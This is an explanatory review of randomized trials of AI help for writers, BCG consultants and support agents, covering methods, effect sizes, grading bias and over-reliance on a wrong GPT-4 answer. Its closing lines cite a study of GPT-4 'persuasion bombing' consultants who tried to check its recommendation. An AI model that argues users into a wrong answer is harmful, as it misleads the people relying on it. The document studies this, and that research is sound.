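# Randomized trials of AI help for professional workers, and what their uneven results imply for forecasts of faster research

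## The three founding studies and how they measured the effect of AI

Three studies founded a growing body of research that compares similar professional workers with and without access to an AI system. Their subjects were professionals writing short business documents, management consultants working through client-style problems, and customer-support agents answering questions by chat. The AI systems were language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions. All three studies found large gains on some work, usually larger for weaker or newer workers, but the consulting study also found a task on which people with AI did worse than people without it. This unevenness matters for forecasts that AI will speed up research, especially AI research, because they depend on how much AI helps skilled people with each part of their work.

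The models in these studies date from 2020 to 2023, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The effect sizes are therefore out of date, but researchers can still look for the mechanisms behind them in current systems.

### Random assignment and the writing experiment

A randomized trial uses chance to decide which workers get an AI tool, then compares their work with that of a control group without it. If workers chose for themselves, the users might write better reports only because the better writers chose the tool. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in traits that nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference in their work to the tool. The difference in outcome that the tool causes is called the treatment effect.

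A treatment effect can be negative or zero, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, distinguishes the term from "uplift", a popular word that implies an improvement.

In the simplest of the three studies, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human-resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, and earned bonuses for good grades. Between the two tasks, half of them, chosen at random, signed up for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They could use it on the second task.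 The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that was not particularly useful for the assignment, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had been given ChatGPT. Three graders read each text, and they agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between two graders of the same text.

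Noy and Zhang randomized access to ChatGPT rather than its use. About 80% of the treatment group used it on the second task, as did between 10% and 20% of the control group, on their own initiative. Comparing the two groups therefore understates the effect of using ChatGPT, and Noy and Zhang call their estimates lower bounds. More people also dropped out of the treatment group (11%) than the control group (6%), which could bias the comparison if those who stayed differ from those who left. The first task helps with this problem because everyone did it without ChatGPT, giving a baseline for each person. The results also held up under a standard calculation that makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

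Noy and Zhang preregistered the experiment with the American Economic Association's trial registry. Before collecting data, researchers who preregister a study file a dated public plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. This makes it much harder to test many outcomes and publish only the favourable ones. *Science* published the study in July 2023.

### The consulting trial

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues used the method inside a company, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm. These were about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level, and most were early in their careers. The paper circulated from September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from the Digital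 Data Design Institute at Harvard.

The trial randomly assigned each consultant to one of two arms. In the product arm, 385 people invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch through 18 linked tasks, including brainstorming, market segmentation and a press release. In the strategy arm, 373 people used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The trial then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time), or GPT-4 with a short course of videos and documents on how to instruct it. Everyone with GPT-4 used the same version, from the end of April 2023, on a platform that logged every exchange. BCG told supervisors about the top 20% of performers, while the bottom 5% lost a form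 of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus.

The researchers tested candidate tasks beforehand and deliberately chose product tasks that GPT-4 would do well from straightforward prompts, and a strategy case that it would get wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials. Random assignment makes the comparison within each arm trustworthy, but the results can't show how common either kind of task is in a consultant's week, because the researchers didn't draw the tasks at random from real work.

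*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* states in a footnote that its preregistration covered neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. The plan did cover the design, conditions, outcome measures and main analyses, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers picked convenient outcomes afterwards. It does not rule out that they arrived at the frontier interpretation after seeing the results. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG, and the company collected the data before passing them to the research team.

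In the strategy arm, about 84% of the consultants without AI recommended the right brand, against about 65% of those with it. That is a gap of 19 percentage points, or a relative fall of about 23%, because 19 is 23% of 84. The paper's main text correctly gives the gap as 19 percentage points, but its abstract describes people with AI as "19% less likely" to be correct, and that wording has been repeated more widely than it should have been.

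### The support-agent rollout

The remaining study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, some of whom received an assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. While agents chatted with a customer, the assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents on the technical problem (Savchuk 2023, *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers*). The main outcome was the number of issues an agent resolved per hour.

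This study used a staggered rollout in which the firm introduced the tool in phases between November 2020 and February 2021. The firm chose the order itself rather than randomizing it, so the study is not a randomized trial, though reviewers often group it with them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), for example, discusses it under the heading of randomized field experiments.

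The researchers estimated the tool's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much agents' output changed after they received the tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. The change in the waiting group stands in for what would have happened without the tool.

To use invented numbers, if agents with the tool go from resolving 2.0 to 2.5 issues an hour while agents still waiting for it go from 2.1 to 2.2, the estimated effect is (2.5 − 2.0) − (2.2 − 2.1) = 0.4 issues an hour. The two groups don't have to start at the same level.

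The groups do need to have been heading the same way, a condition statisticians call parallel trends. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023), a study of online medical consultations, defines it as the assumption that, without the treatment, the treated group's expected outcomes would have followed a path parallel to those of the untreated group. Nobody can observe that path. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the treatment, but this is reassurance rather than proof. New hires improve quickly with or without AI, so if managers had given the tool first to teams full of recent hires, the method would count their ordinary learning as an effect of the tool. Comparing agents with equal time in the job guards against that mistake, but managers might have had other reasons for putting one team first that would also bias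 the result.

The estimate also depends on two other conditions. First, agents must not change how they work before the tool arrives because they know it is coming, which *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) states as the assumption of no anticipation. Second, the tool must not affect agents who are still waiting for it. If colleagues with the assistant share good answers with them, the waiting group improves too and the estimate comes out too small. If the firm had assigned start dates at random, the first concern, about trends, would largely have gone away, because the early and late groups would have been alike.

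| Study | Participants | Model | Work | Assignment | Main outcome measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals, recruited online | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), early 2023 | Two short writing tasks | Random, two groups | Time taken; grades from blinded professionals |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 BCG consultants | GPT-4, April 2023 | Product launch in 18 tasks, or one strategy case | Random, two arms with three conditions each | Product: quality, share of tasks completed, time. Strategy: correctness, time, coherence of the argument |
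| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents at one firm | Assistant based on GPT-3, 2020–21 | Live customer chats | Staggered rollout, not random | Issues resolved per hour |

The more rigorously a study assigned access to AI, the less realistic its tasks were. The support agents did their actual jobs for months, with real customers. The writers did two exercises for strangers on the internet. The consultants' tasks were between these in realism, because the cases were invented but their own employer was watching.

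### Tasks, workflows and jobs

A task is a single piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as drafting a press release. A workflow is a series of tasks that depend on one another, such as choosing a market, designing a product for it and drafting the press release. A job is everything one person is responsible for, including meetings, decisions about what to do next and anything that goes wrong.

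How far a result generalizes depends on whether the study measured a task, a workflow or a whole job. Noy and Zhang measured tasks. The product arm at BCG measured something close to a small workflow, and the support study measured the central task of a job repeatedly under real conditions. None of them measured a whole job, where the gain can be smaller than on a single task. If drafting takes a fifth of someone's week, doubling the speed of drafting frees a tenth of the week, and only if no other work has to wait. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization, note that task-level gains had not yet shown up as higher measured output in surveys of workers and firms.

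Workflows also matter because AI can be good at one step and bad at the next. Dell'Acqua and colleagues named this pattern the jagged technological frontier. The frontier separates the tasks that a model does well from those it does badly, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it. Whether a task lies inside or outside the frontier depends on the model and can change with a new release.

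The idea of a frontier could be circular. If "outside the frontier" meant "where AI makes people's work worse", AI would do harm there by definition. The pretests at BCG avoid this because they classified tasks by what GPT-4 produced, before the trial measured how consultants performed when using it. People can still discard a bad draft, so whether they do worse outside the frontier has to be tested.

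### What a test score leaves out

Most evidence on AI ability comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which researchers score a model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) points out that even benchmarks built to resemble paid work generally grade what the model produces without a person using it. A model can do well on its own and still fail to help its users. *AI and jobs* describes an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI system was more accurate than roughly three-quarters of them, but giving them its predictions slowed them down and did not improve their diagnoses on average, because they combined the predictions poorly with their own judgement.

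This is why people who forecast the pace of AI research have reason to care about consultants and support agents. To predict faster research from a model's score on research problems, a forecaster also has to know whether researchers give the model the right tasks, notice when it is wrong, and save more time than they spend checking. The founding studies measured how much AI help improved the work of skilled people in other fields. How well people use a model matters a great deal wherever a person still chooses the problem or judges the result, and less where the model carries out a piece of research alone.

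Some trials have tested AI help on research itself, but they can be very small. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study of AI help in reproducing the computational results of 20 papers. Its five participants were all coauthors of the study, and they knew when they had AI. They finished faster with it, but five people were too few to show whether AI helped a lot in some fields and not at all in others. The bigger studies were able to examine that kind of difference.

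## Large gains on tasks the model can do

In Noy and Zhang's trial, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on a short writing task by 40% and raised their grades by 18%. In a trial at BCG, consultants with GPT-4 finished product-launch tasks about 25% faster than those without it, and their grades were about 32% higher. The tasks in both trials suited the model, and most people with access to it submitted the model's text with few changes.

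### Faster and better short texts

The writing tasks included cover letters for grant applications, emails about a company reorganization, and analysis plans to help a firm decide which customers should get push notifications, according to MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*. Most participants had done similar work before and thought the tasks were realistic.

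They also had good reason to try hard. Everyone earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses, which came to about $17 an hour on a survey platform where $12 was standard. Some people received a dollar for every point of their grade, and others received that plus $3 for a high grade (6 or 7). The graders earned a larger bonus the more closely their grades matched those of other people reading the same texts, which rewards careful grading but also guessing what other graders will like.

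On the second task, people in the control group took 27 minutes on average, and people with access to ChatGPT took about 11 minutes less. The control group's average grade was 3.80 on the 7-point scale, and the ChatGPT group's was 4.53. Noy and Zhang estimated the gain in quality from each person's change between the first task and the second, and put it at 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, a gain of that size lifts an average text above about two-thirds of those from people without ChatGPT. Separate grades for writing, content and originality rose by similar amounts. Nearly everyone with ChatGPT saved time, but the gains in quality went mainly to people whose first text had scored poorly.

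People might have used ChatGPT to finish early even if the work was worse, so Noy and Zhang varied the incentives. Time savings were about the same among people who could earn the extra $3 for a high grade. Another arm, with a fifth of the participants, required everyone to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so only quality could differ. Grades in that arm rose by 0.33 standard deviations, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

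After the second task, Noy and Zhang also showed some of the treatment group their own first text and let them revise it with ChatGPT. Of these people, 19% replaced their text with ChatGPT's version and another 17% used ChatGPT to edit it. Those who used it evidently thought it could improve their work, though almost two-thirds of the people given the option left their text unchanged.

### What ChatGPT replaced

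Noy and Zhang's evidence suggests that the writing tool they tested raised productivity by doing the writer's work, rather than by helping the writer produce something that neither the writer nor the tool would produce alone.

In the treatment group, 33% said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output without editing it, and 53% said they had edited it. Noy and Zhang also saved each person's text every minute, and found that people who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of them for two minutes or less. Typical edits filled in a placeholder or moved a sentence. People who spent longer on the text after pasting did not get higher grades. The graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output did.

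The self-reports are less reliable than the snapshots. In their March 2023 working paper, Noy and Zhang reported that 68% of participants said they submitted unedited text, twice the figure in the journal version. The time participants stayed active after pasting, measured from the snapshots, was about three minutes in both versions.

The working paper also reports how people said they spent their time. Without ChatGPT, they spent about a quarter of it brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. Drafting time fell from about 13 minutes (half of 27) to 4 or less (under a quarter of 16), which accounts for most of the 11 minutes people saved overall.

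By the same arithmetic, people with ChatGPT spent at least eight minutes editing, which is hard to reconcile with three minutes of activity after pasting. Snapshots of a text may miss time spent reading it or typing instructions to ChatGPT in another window. People may also misjudge how they spent their time.

Since participants added so little, the experiment mostly compared ChatGPT's own text with what a professional writes in 27 minutes. It also tested whether people would accept the help. It provides much less evidence about work where the model's draft is poor and someone has to fix it.

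### Unchecked facts and use at work

Nobody checked whether the texts were true. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang considered adding a factual requirement, but concluded that asking people to look up one or two facts would feel artificial and that checking every assertion in an open-ended research task would cost too much.

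This matters because GPT-3.5 was an unreliable source of facts, and in most real jobs somebody has to check them. If checking takes five minutes, nearly half of the 11 minutes saved are gone, and if it takes more than 11, the tool slows people down. Noy told MIT News to expect smaller time savings in real work because of this checking and because writing the instructions also takes time.

Noy and Zhang later surveyed the participants about using ChatGPT at work. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the treatment group had used it at work in the past week, against 18% of the control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. Because access was assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the experiment. One short session of instruction and practice raised use at work for at least two months, which suggests that many people in the control group didn't know the tool well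 enough.

The surveys did not measure whether these people became more productive. Those who used ChatGPT at work rated its usefulness 3.66 out of 5 two weeks later, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their company, products or customers. Another third didn't know about it or had no account, and the rest said their workplace banned it or it was usually unavailable during the day.

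### Launching a shoe with GPT-4

The product arm of the BCG trial tested a longer chain of work. After inventing a drink as a warm-up, its 385 consultants had 90 minutes for 18 tasks on developing a new shoe. They started by listing at least ten ideas for an underserved market or sport, then chose one, described a prototype and named it. Later they had to divide the market into segments, write a slogan for each, plan a focus group, list competitors and send the boss a 500-word memo. The last task was to outline a 2,500-word magazine article about the process. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the sequence matched the company's own, except for one missing step, fitting the new shoe into existing product lines.

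Of the people with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once. The results below come from the 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. "Training" means the short course on how to instruct the model.

| Measure | No AI (130 people) | GPT-4 (129) | GPT-4 with training (126) | Average change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% | +12.2% |
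| Seconds to reach the last task | 5,023 | 3,635 | 3,894 | −25.1% |
| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 | +32% |

People without AI completed 82.4% of the tasks, or about 15 of 18. The completion rate was 9.0 percentage points higher with GPT-4 and 11.1 points higher with GPT-4 and training. The average gain of about 10 points is a 12.2% increase over the control group's rate. People with AI finished between 16 and 17 tasks.

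The consultants had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers timed how long they took to reach the last task, which was deliberately long. Consultants using GPT-4 reached it 1,388 seconds sooner without training and 1,129 seconds sooner with it, an average saving of about 21 minutes, or 25% of the control group's time. Taking 25% less time means doing a third more work per hour, so "25% faster" slightly understates the result. The time limit also hides part of the effect, because the researchers couldn't measure how long people without AI would have needed to finish everything.

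Three graders, all business students at a top school, scored the quality of each answer, judging creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness depending on the task. Compared with the control group, scores were 1.31 points higher with GPT-4 and 1.48 points higher with GPT-4 and training, an average gain of 32%. The 2023 working paper, which used two graders per answer, found a lower control score of 4.10 and larger gains, so its headline figure was about 40%. The journal version replaces that figure with 32%, which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard now also gives in its summary.

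A percentage gain in a grade depends on how generously the graders mark. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and it gave the control group an average of 7.1, much higher than the human graders did. The gains under GPT-4's grading were 1.22 and 1.35 points, close to those under human grading, but they amounted to only 17% and 19% because the control group's average was so much higher.

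Comparing ranks avoids the problem. The journal version's ranking statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen one without it on quality about 93% of the time, or 98% if the one with GPT-4 also had training. The two groups' scores hardly overlapped, which is remarkable given how carefully the same firm had selected everyone.

As in the writing experiment, the model wrote much of the text. For the 2023 working paper, the researchers compared each answer with the most similar reply in that person's GPT-4 log by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. They converted this count to a scale from 0 (no text kept) to 1 (a verbatim copy). The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by changing a few words.

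Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text got higher grades, and those with training kept more of it. The researchers point out that keeping more text doesn't necessarily mean people had stopped thinking. Someone might spend ten minutes refining instructions before copying the reply, and would score the same 0.87 as someone who copied without thinking. The link with grades is also only a correlation, because the consultants weren't randomly assigned to copy more or less.

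GPT-4 also made the consultants' shoe ideas more alike. The researchers measured this with software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, comparing each person's ideas with everyone else's in the same condition. When they asked ChatGPT the same question in 100 separate sessions with no person involved, the ideas were even more alike. The quality scores don't reflect this loss of variety, because graders judged answers one at a time. The loss would matter to a company that collects ideas from a hundred employees in the hope of finding one exceptional idea. The similarity measure doesn't show whether the best ideas were worse.

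### Did polish charm the graders?

GPT-4 produces fluent, well-organized prose even when the content is thin, so the graders may have rewarded presentation. Hiding who had used AI doesn't prevent this, since a grader can like the style without knowing where it came from. In the trial's other arm, graders rated recommendations from people with AI as more coherent even when the recommendations were wrong, which gives some support to this concern.

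The researchers first controlled for the number and rate of spelling and grammar errors, and the gains barely changed. Fewer errors therefore don't explain the gains, but an answer can also look better because it is longer, has tidier headings or sounds more confident.

The researchers then hired new graders with experience in footwear design. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* calls them design experts, though they were students of product or industrial design at leading programmes. The graders did two separate jobs, with very different results.

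| Graders and what they judged | Score without AI | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, answers to all 18 tasks | 4.38 | 1.31 (30%) | 1.48 (34%) |
| Design students, answers to all 18 tasks | 4.50 | 1.61 (36%) | 1.75 (39%) |
| Design students, creativity of single ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 (12%) | 0.57 (14%) |

When three of the design students regraded the answers to all 18 tasks, the gains were larger than in the original grading, so the result doesn't depend on the tastes of business students. But the regrading can't show whether polished prose raised the scores, because the new graders read the same texts. If polish sways business students, it may well sway designers too.

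Rating the ideas one by one was a tougher test. The researchers split everyone's answers to the first task into about 3,850 separate ideas, put them in random order, and told the graders to score only creativity and ignore spelling and grammar. The length and layout of a list could no longer raise its score, and the gain dropped to between 12% and 14%.

Polish may account for only part of the other 20 points or so of the headline gain. Different graders can't explain the drop, since students from the same small group gave the highest marks of all to the full answers. But the two exercises differ in other ways. The ratings of single ideas covered only one of the 18 tasks, and the graders judged creativity from a designer's point of view, without considering whether the shoe would sell. GPT-4 may have helped more with memos and market segments than with ideas. The wording of each idea probably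 kept some polish too.

Most likely, GPT-4 improved the substance of the ideas by clearly less than the headline 32%, and an unknown part of the remaining gain was presentation. How much this matters depends on the task. Polish improves a press release or a slogan, where the wording is the product, but it can hide a weak argument in a market analysis.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* presents the agreement between different kinds of graders as strong evidence that AI text had not fooled them, but its discussion section names possible bias in subjective grades as a key limitation. It is safer to assume that the grades may be biased, because the company in the exercise was fictional and had no sales or customers against which to check them.

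### What an average over chosen tasks means

The researchers chose the 18 tasks because GPT-4 did them well in pretests, so the average gain isn't a reliable estimate of the gain on typical consulting work.

To estimate that, one would need two more numbers. If *s* is the share of a consultant's tasks that are like the shoe tasks, then

average effect = *s* × (effect on tasks like these) + (1 − *s*) × (effect on all other tasks).

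The product arm measured AI's effect only on tasks the model can do. Suppose AI raises quality by 32% on those tasks and lowers it by 10% on all others, where the 10% is invented, as are the values of *s* below. The trial result is then compatible with an average gain of about 15% if *s*, the share of tasks the model can do, is 60%, and with an average loss of nearly 2% if *s* is 20%.

The large gain was still a real discovery, because the pretests didn't guarantee it. GPT-4 could have written good answers that were no better than the consultants' own, or the consultants could have ignored them. These were highly selected professionals working on familiar material, with their standing at the firm at stake, and they still did much better with the model's help.

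Some evidence also suggests that such tasks weren't rare, which makes a very small *s* unlikely. A senior partner at BCG said the tasks were close to part of the consultants' daily work, and 11 senior leaders at the firm confirmed in a survey that the underlying skills mattered for hiring and promotion. The 2023 working paper also reports that the researchers had difficulty designing a task on which consultants would consistently beat the AI.

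Noy and Zhang's tasks were selective in a similar way. Each needed a short, self-contained description so that strangers could do it online, which also made it easy to paste into ChatGPT. Real assignments are often vaguer, and working out what the client or the boss wants can take much of the effort. For such reasons, Noy and Zhang expected the direct gains in the wider economy to be somewhat lower than in their experiment. They also expected people to contribute more in open-ended work, by going back and forth with the model instead of submitting its first answer.

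## Losses on a task just beyond the model's ability

The other 373 consultants in the BCG trial advised a fictional chief executive on which of three clothing brands to back. GPT-4's first answer to this case was wrong. Of the consultants with access to GPT-4, 35% chose a wrong brand, compared with 16% of those without it. But those with access finished sooner and wrote more convincing recommendations.

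### A case with the answer in the interview notes

The company, Kleding, sold clothes under separate brands for men, women and children. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of the brands' financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. According to BCG's own account of the trial, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the consultants had to name the one brand the chief executive should invest in to raise revenue, and support the choice with figures or quotations. They also had to suggest how to improve the brand. Their baseline task was a similar question about the company's sales channels.

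BCG and the researchers adapted the case from those the firm uses in job interviews. They designed the spreadsheet to look complete, so that a reader could pick a brand from the figures alone, but the interview notes contained details that changed what the figures meant. As a hypothetical example, the spreadsheet might show one brand's sales growing fastest, while a manager mentions in an interview that the growth came from a single order that won't be repeated.

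GPT-4 gave the wrong answer even when it had the instructions, the data and the interview notes. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews. Consultants could solve the case by reading the notes themselves or by guiding GPT-4 through it step by step.

The case also called for persuasive writing, and GPT-4 was good at arguing for a brand even though it was bad at choosing which one to argue for.

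### More convincing and more often wrong

The table gives the results from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. "Training" again means the short course on how to instruct the model.

| Measure | No AI (129 people) | GPT-4 (119) | GPT-4 with training (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Number who chose a wrong brand | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes (−18%) | 26 minutes (−30%) |
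| Coherence of the recommendation, 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 (+18%) | 7.33 (+25%) |

AI lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 19 percentage points, which the abstract misstates as 19%. The paper also gives the drops in the two AI groups as 13.9% and 24.5%, but these are percentage points too. The relative drops are 16% and 29%, or 23% on average. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 28 points for the average loss, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

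The relative figure also indicates roughly how many consultants GPT-4 misled. About 84 in every 100 would have solved the case alone, but only 65 in 100 solved it with AI. GPT-4 therefore misled 23% of those who would have succeeded alone, or more if it also helped some who would have failed. Most people with GPT-4 still got the right answer, so they can't simply have accepted its first reply.

Consultants in this arm could move on as soon as they finished, but BCG didn't reward them for finishing early. A senior head of office told the researchers that the firm ignores hours spent when it evaluates work delivered on schedule. The time saved would just offset the errors if only time per correct answer mattered, but a client who invests in the wrong brand loses much more than the consultant's time is worth.

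Business students and BCG consultants who had no part in the trial gave the coherence scores, judging how clear, persuasive and well argued each recommendation was. The researchers didn't tell them which brand was right. People who chose a wrong brand without AI averaged 5.3. GPT-4 added 1.8 points, or 1.4 for people with training, after adjustment for background and baseline work. Wrong recommendations written with AI therefore scored about 7, higher than the average of just under 6 for correct ones written without it.

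This comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect on wrong answers, because only 20 people answered incorrectly without AI, and they may have been weaker consultants than the 85 who answered incorrectly with it. But a manager reading finished recommendations faces the same mix of people, and a manager who judged these recommendations by the quality of their arguments would often have preferred the wrong ones.

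### The effect of training

The course took about 30 minutes. According to Candelon and colleagues, it explained good ways to use GPT-4, showed consultants an example, and had them practise on the baseline case they had just finished. In this arm, it also showed them how GPT-4 can fail at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. Even so, the trained consultants were right less often (60% of the time) than those who had GPT-4 without training (70.6%).

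Candelon and colleagues call this result considerably worse and suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The evidence for harm is weaker than their wording implies. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the difference between the two groups has a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which background factors the analysis includes. If training had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 8% to 10% of such trials. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

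A rough 95% range for the effect of training runs from a 1-point gain to a 22-point loss. The course probably did some harm and almost certainly didn't help much, even though it included an explicit warning.

The difference in time is clearer. Trained consultants finished nearly five minutes sooner than untrained ones who also had GPT-4, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. In the product arm, trained consultants had kept more of GPT-4's text and received higher grades. Both results could arise if the course made people readier to hand GPT-4 the whole job, which would help when the model's answer was good and hurt when it was bad. Overconfidence would produce much the same pattern, and we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

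Consultants also can't tell from a general warning whether the model is wrong on the case at hand, which is what they most need to know. Whether people can learn to recognize such cases is a separate question.

### How people come to rely on a wrong answer

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when one's own work would have been better. The control group's results suggest that most of the consultants who got the case wrong using GPT-4 could have solved it without the model.

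The likely sequence starts when a consultant pastes the case into GPT-4 and soon has a recommendation with reasons. The answer looks finished, and reading the interview notes closely would take much longer, so the consultant checks GPT-4's reasons instead. They fit the spreadsheet, which seems complete, but the crucial detail is only in the notes. The consultant then asks for more supporting points or improves the wording, which makes the wrong choice look better justified.

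The shorter working times fit this account, as do informal conversations after the trial, in which many participants told BCG staff that they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. Candelon and colleagues add that GPT-4 wrote its recommendation first and the reasons afterwards. Reasons written in that order may not indicate whether the recommendation is sound.

Before leading the BCG trial, Dell'Acqua wrote *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a paper on why people stop checking AI advice. Its mathematical model describes someone who must make a yes-or-no decision and can either trust an AI's advice or make the effort to find the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the advice has a 75% chance of being right, trusting it is worth 0.75 on average and checking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the person checks.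 If a better AI's advice has a 95% chance of being right, trusting it is worth 0.95, so the person stops checking. Decisions that were always right are now wrong 5% of the time, even though the AI has improved.

For simplicity, Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, but notes that the same tension would remain if effort only made a right answer more likely. The person in the model also knows how reliable the AI is, and sensibly accepts a few errors in return for less work. The consultants didn't know how reliable GPT-4 was on their case, and those who trusted its first answer badly overestimated it. People can therefore rely on AI too much because they have good reasons to save effort or because they are wrong about how reliable it is. Better information about the AI would correct the wrong belief, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to check advice that is usually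 right.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, whose rates averaged about $40 an hour and who could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications, deciding only whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters randomly received either no AI or one of three algorithms, which were right about 75%, about 85% or practically all of the time. Those with an algorithm learned its accuracy from the instructions and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

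| Recruiter's AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Practically always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest finding is that recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% algorithm. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap. The evidence is much weaker for the often-quoted finding that recruiters did better with the worse AI. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be luck (p is about 0.5). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, the difference was just at the edge of statistical significance.

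The figures for the 75% algorithm are also hard to reconcile. If recruiters disagreed with it on 47 of every 100 applications and still got about 75 right, they must have overruled it on about 24 of the 25 it got wrong. That would be very surprising for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the figure for following advice may not measure simple agreement.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects to how others have used the recruiter study. Ethan Mollick, a coauthor of the BCG trial, wrote in the book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, and connected this to what happened to the BCG consultants. Collins points out that recruiters with the 85% algorithm were slightly more accurate than those without AI, and would have done better still if they had simply followed it. On average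 they trusted it too little. Collins also doubts that the accuracy gap would reappear if the experiment were repeated, because the instructions described the two algorithms in nearly the same words, such as performing "well" and "very well". Collins is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort.

The recruiter study therefore supports only part of the explanation for the consultants' losses, that people look less closely when they think the AI is good. Of the two studies, only the BCG trial shows people doing worse with good AI than with no AI, on a case where the model's first answer was wrong.

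Psychologists were already studying a similar problem, called automation bias, in the 1990s. People's decisions can get worse when an automated aid gives them imperfect guidance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites work going back to a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka and colleagues, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* It also cites a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", which can reduce over-reliance by making people think for themselves before they take a tool's advice.

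The consulting paper suggests that such losses can also arise when an AI does very well on neighbouring tasks. This is plausible, since a person who has watched GPT-4 write excellent memos may expect its strategy to be excellent too. But the trial didn't test this, because no consultant took part in both arms. Someone could test it by giving one group several tasks the model does well before the strategy case, and another group the strategy case straight away.

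### Checking an answer by asking the model

Some consultants did challenge GPT-4's recommendation, but in the same chat. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the BCG trial, studied these exchanges in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025). According to Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they followed 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers on the clothing case, and logged 4,339 prompts.

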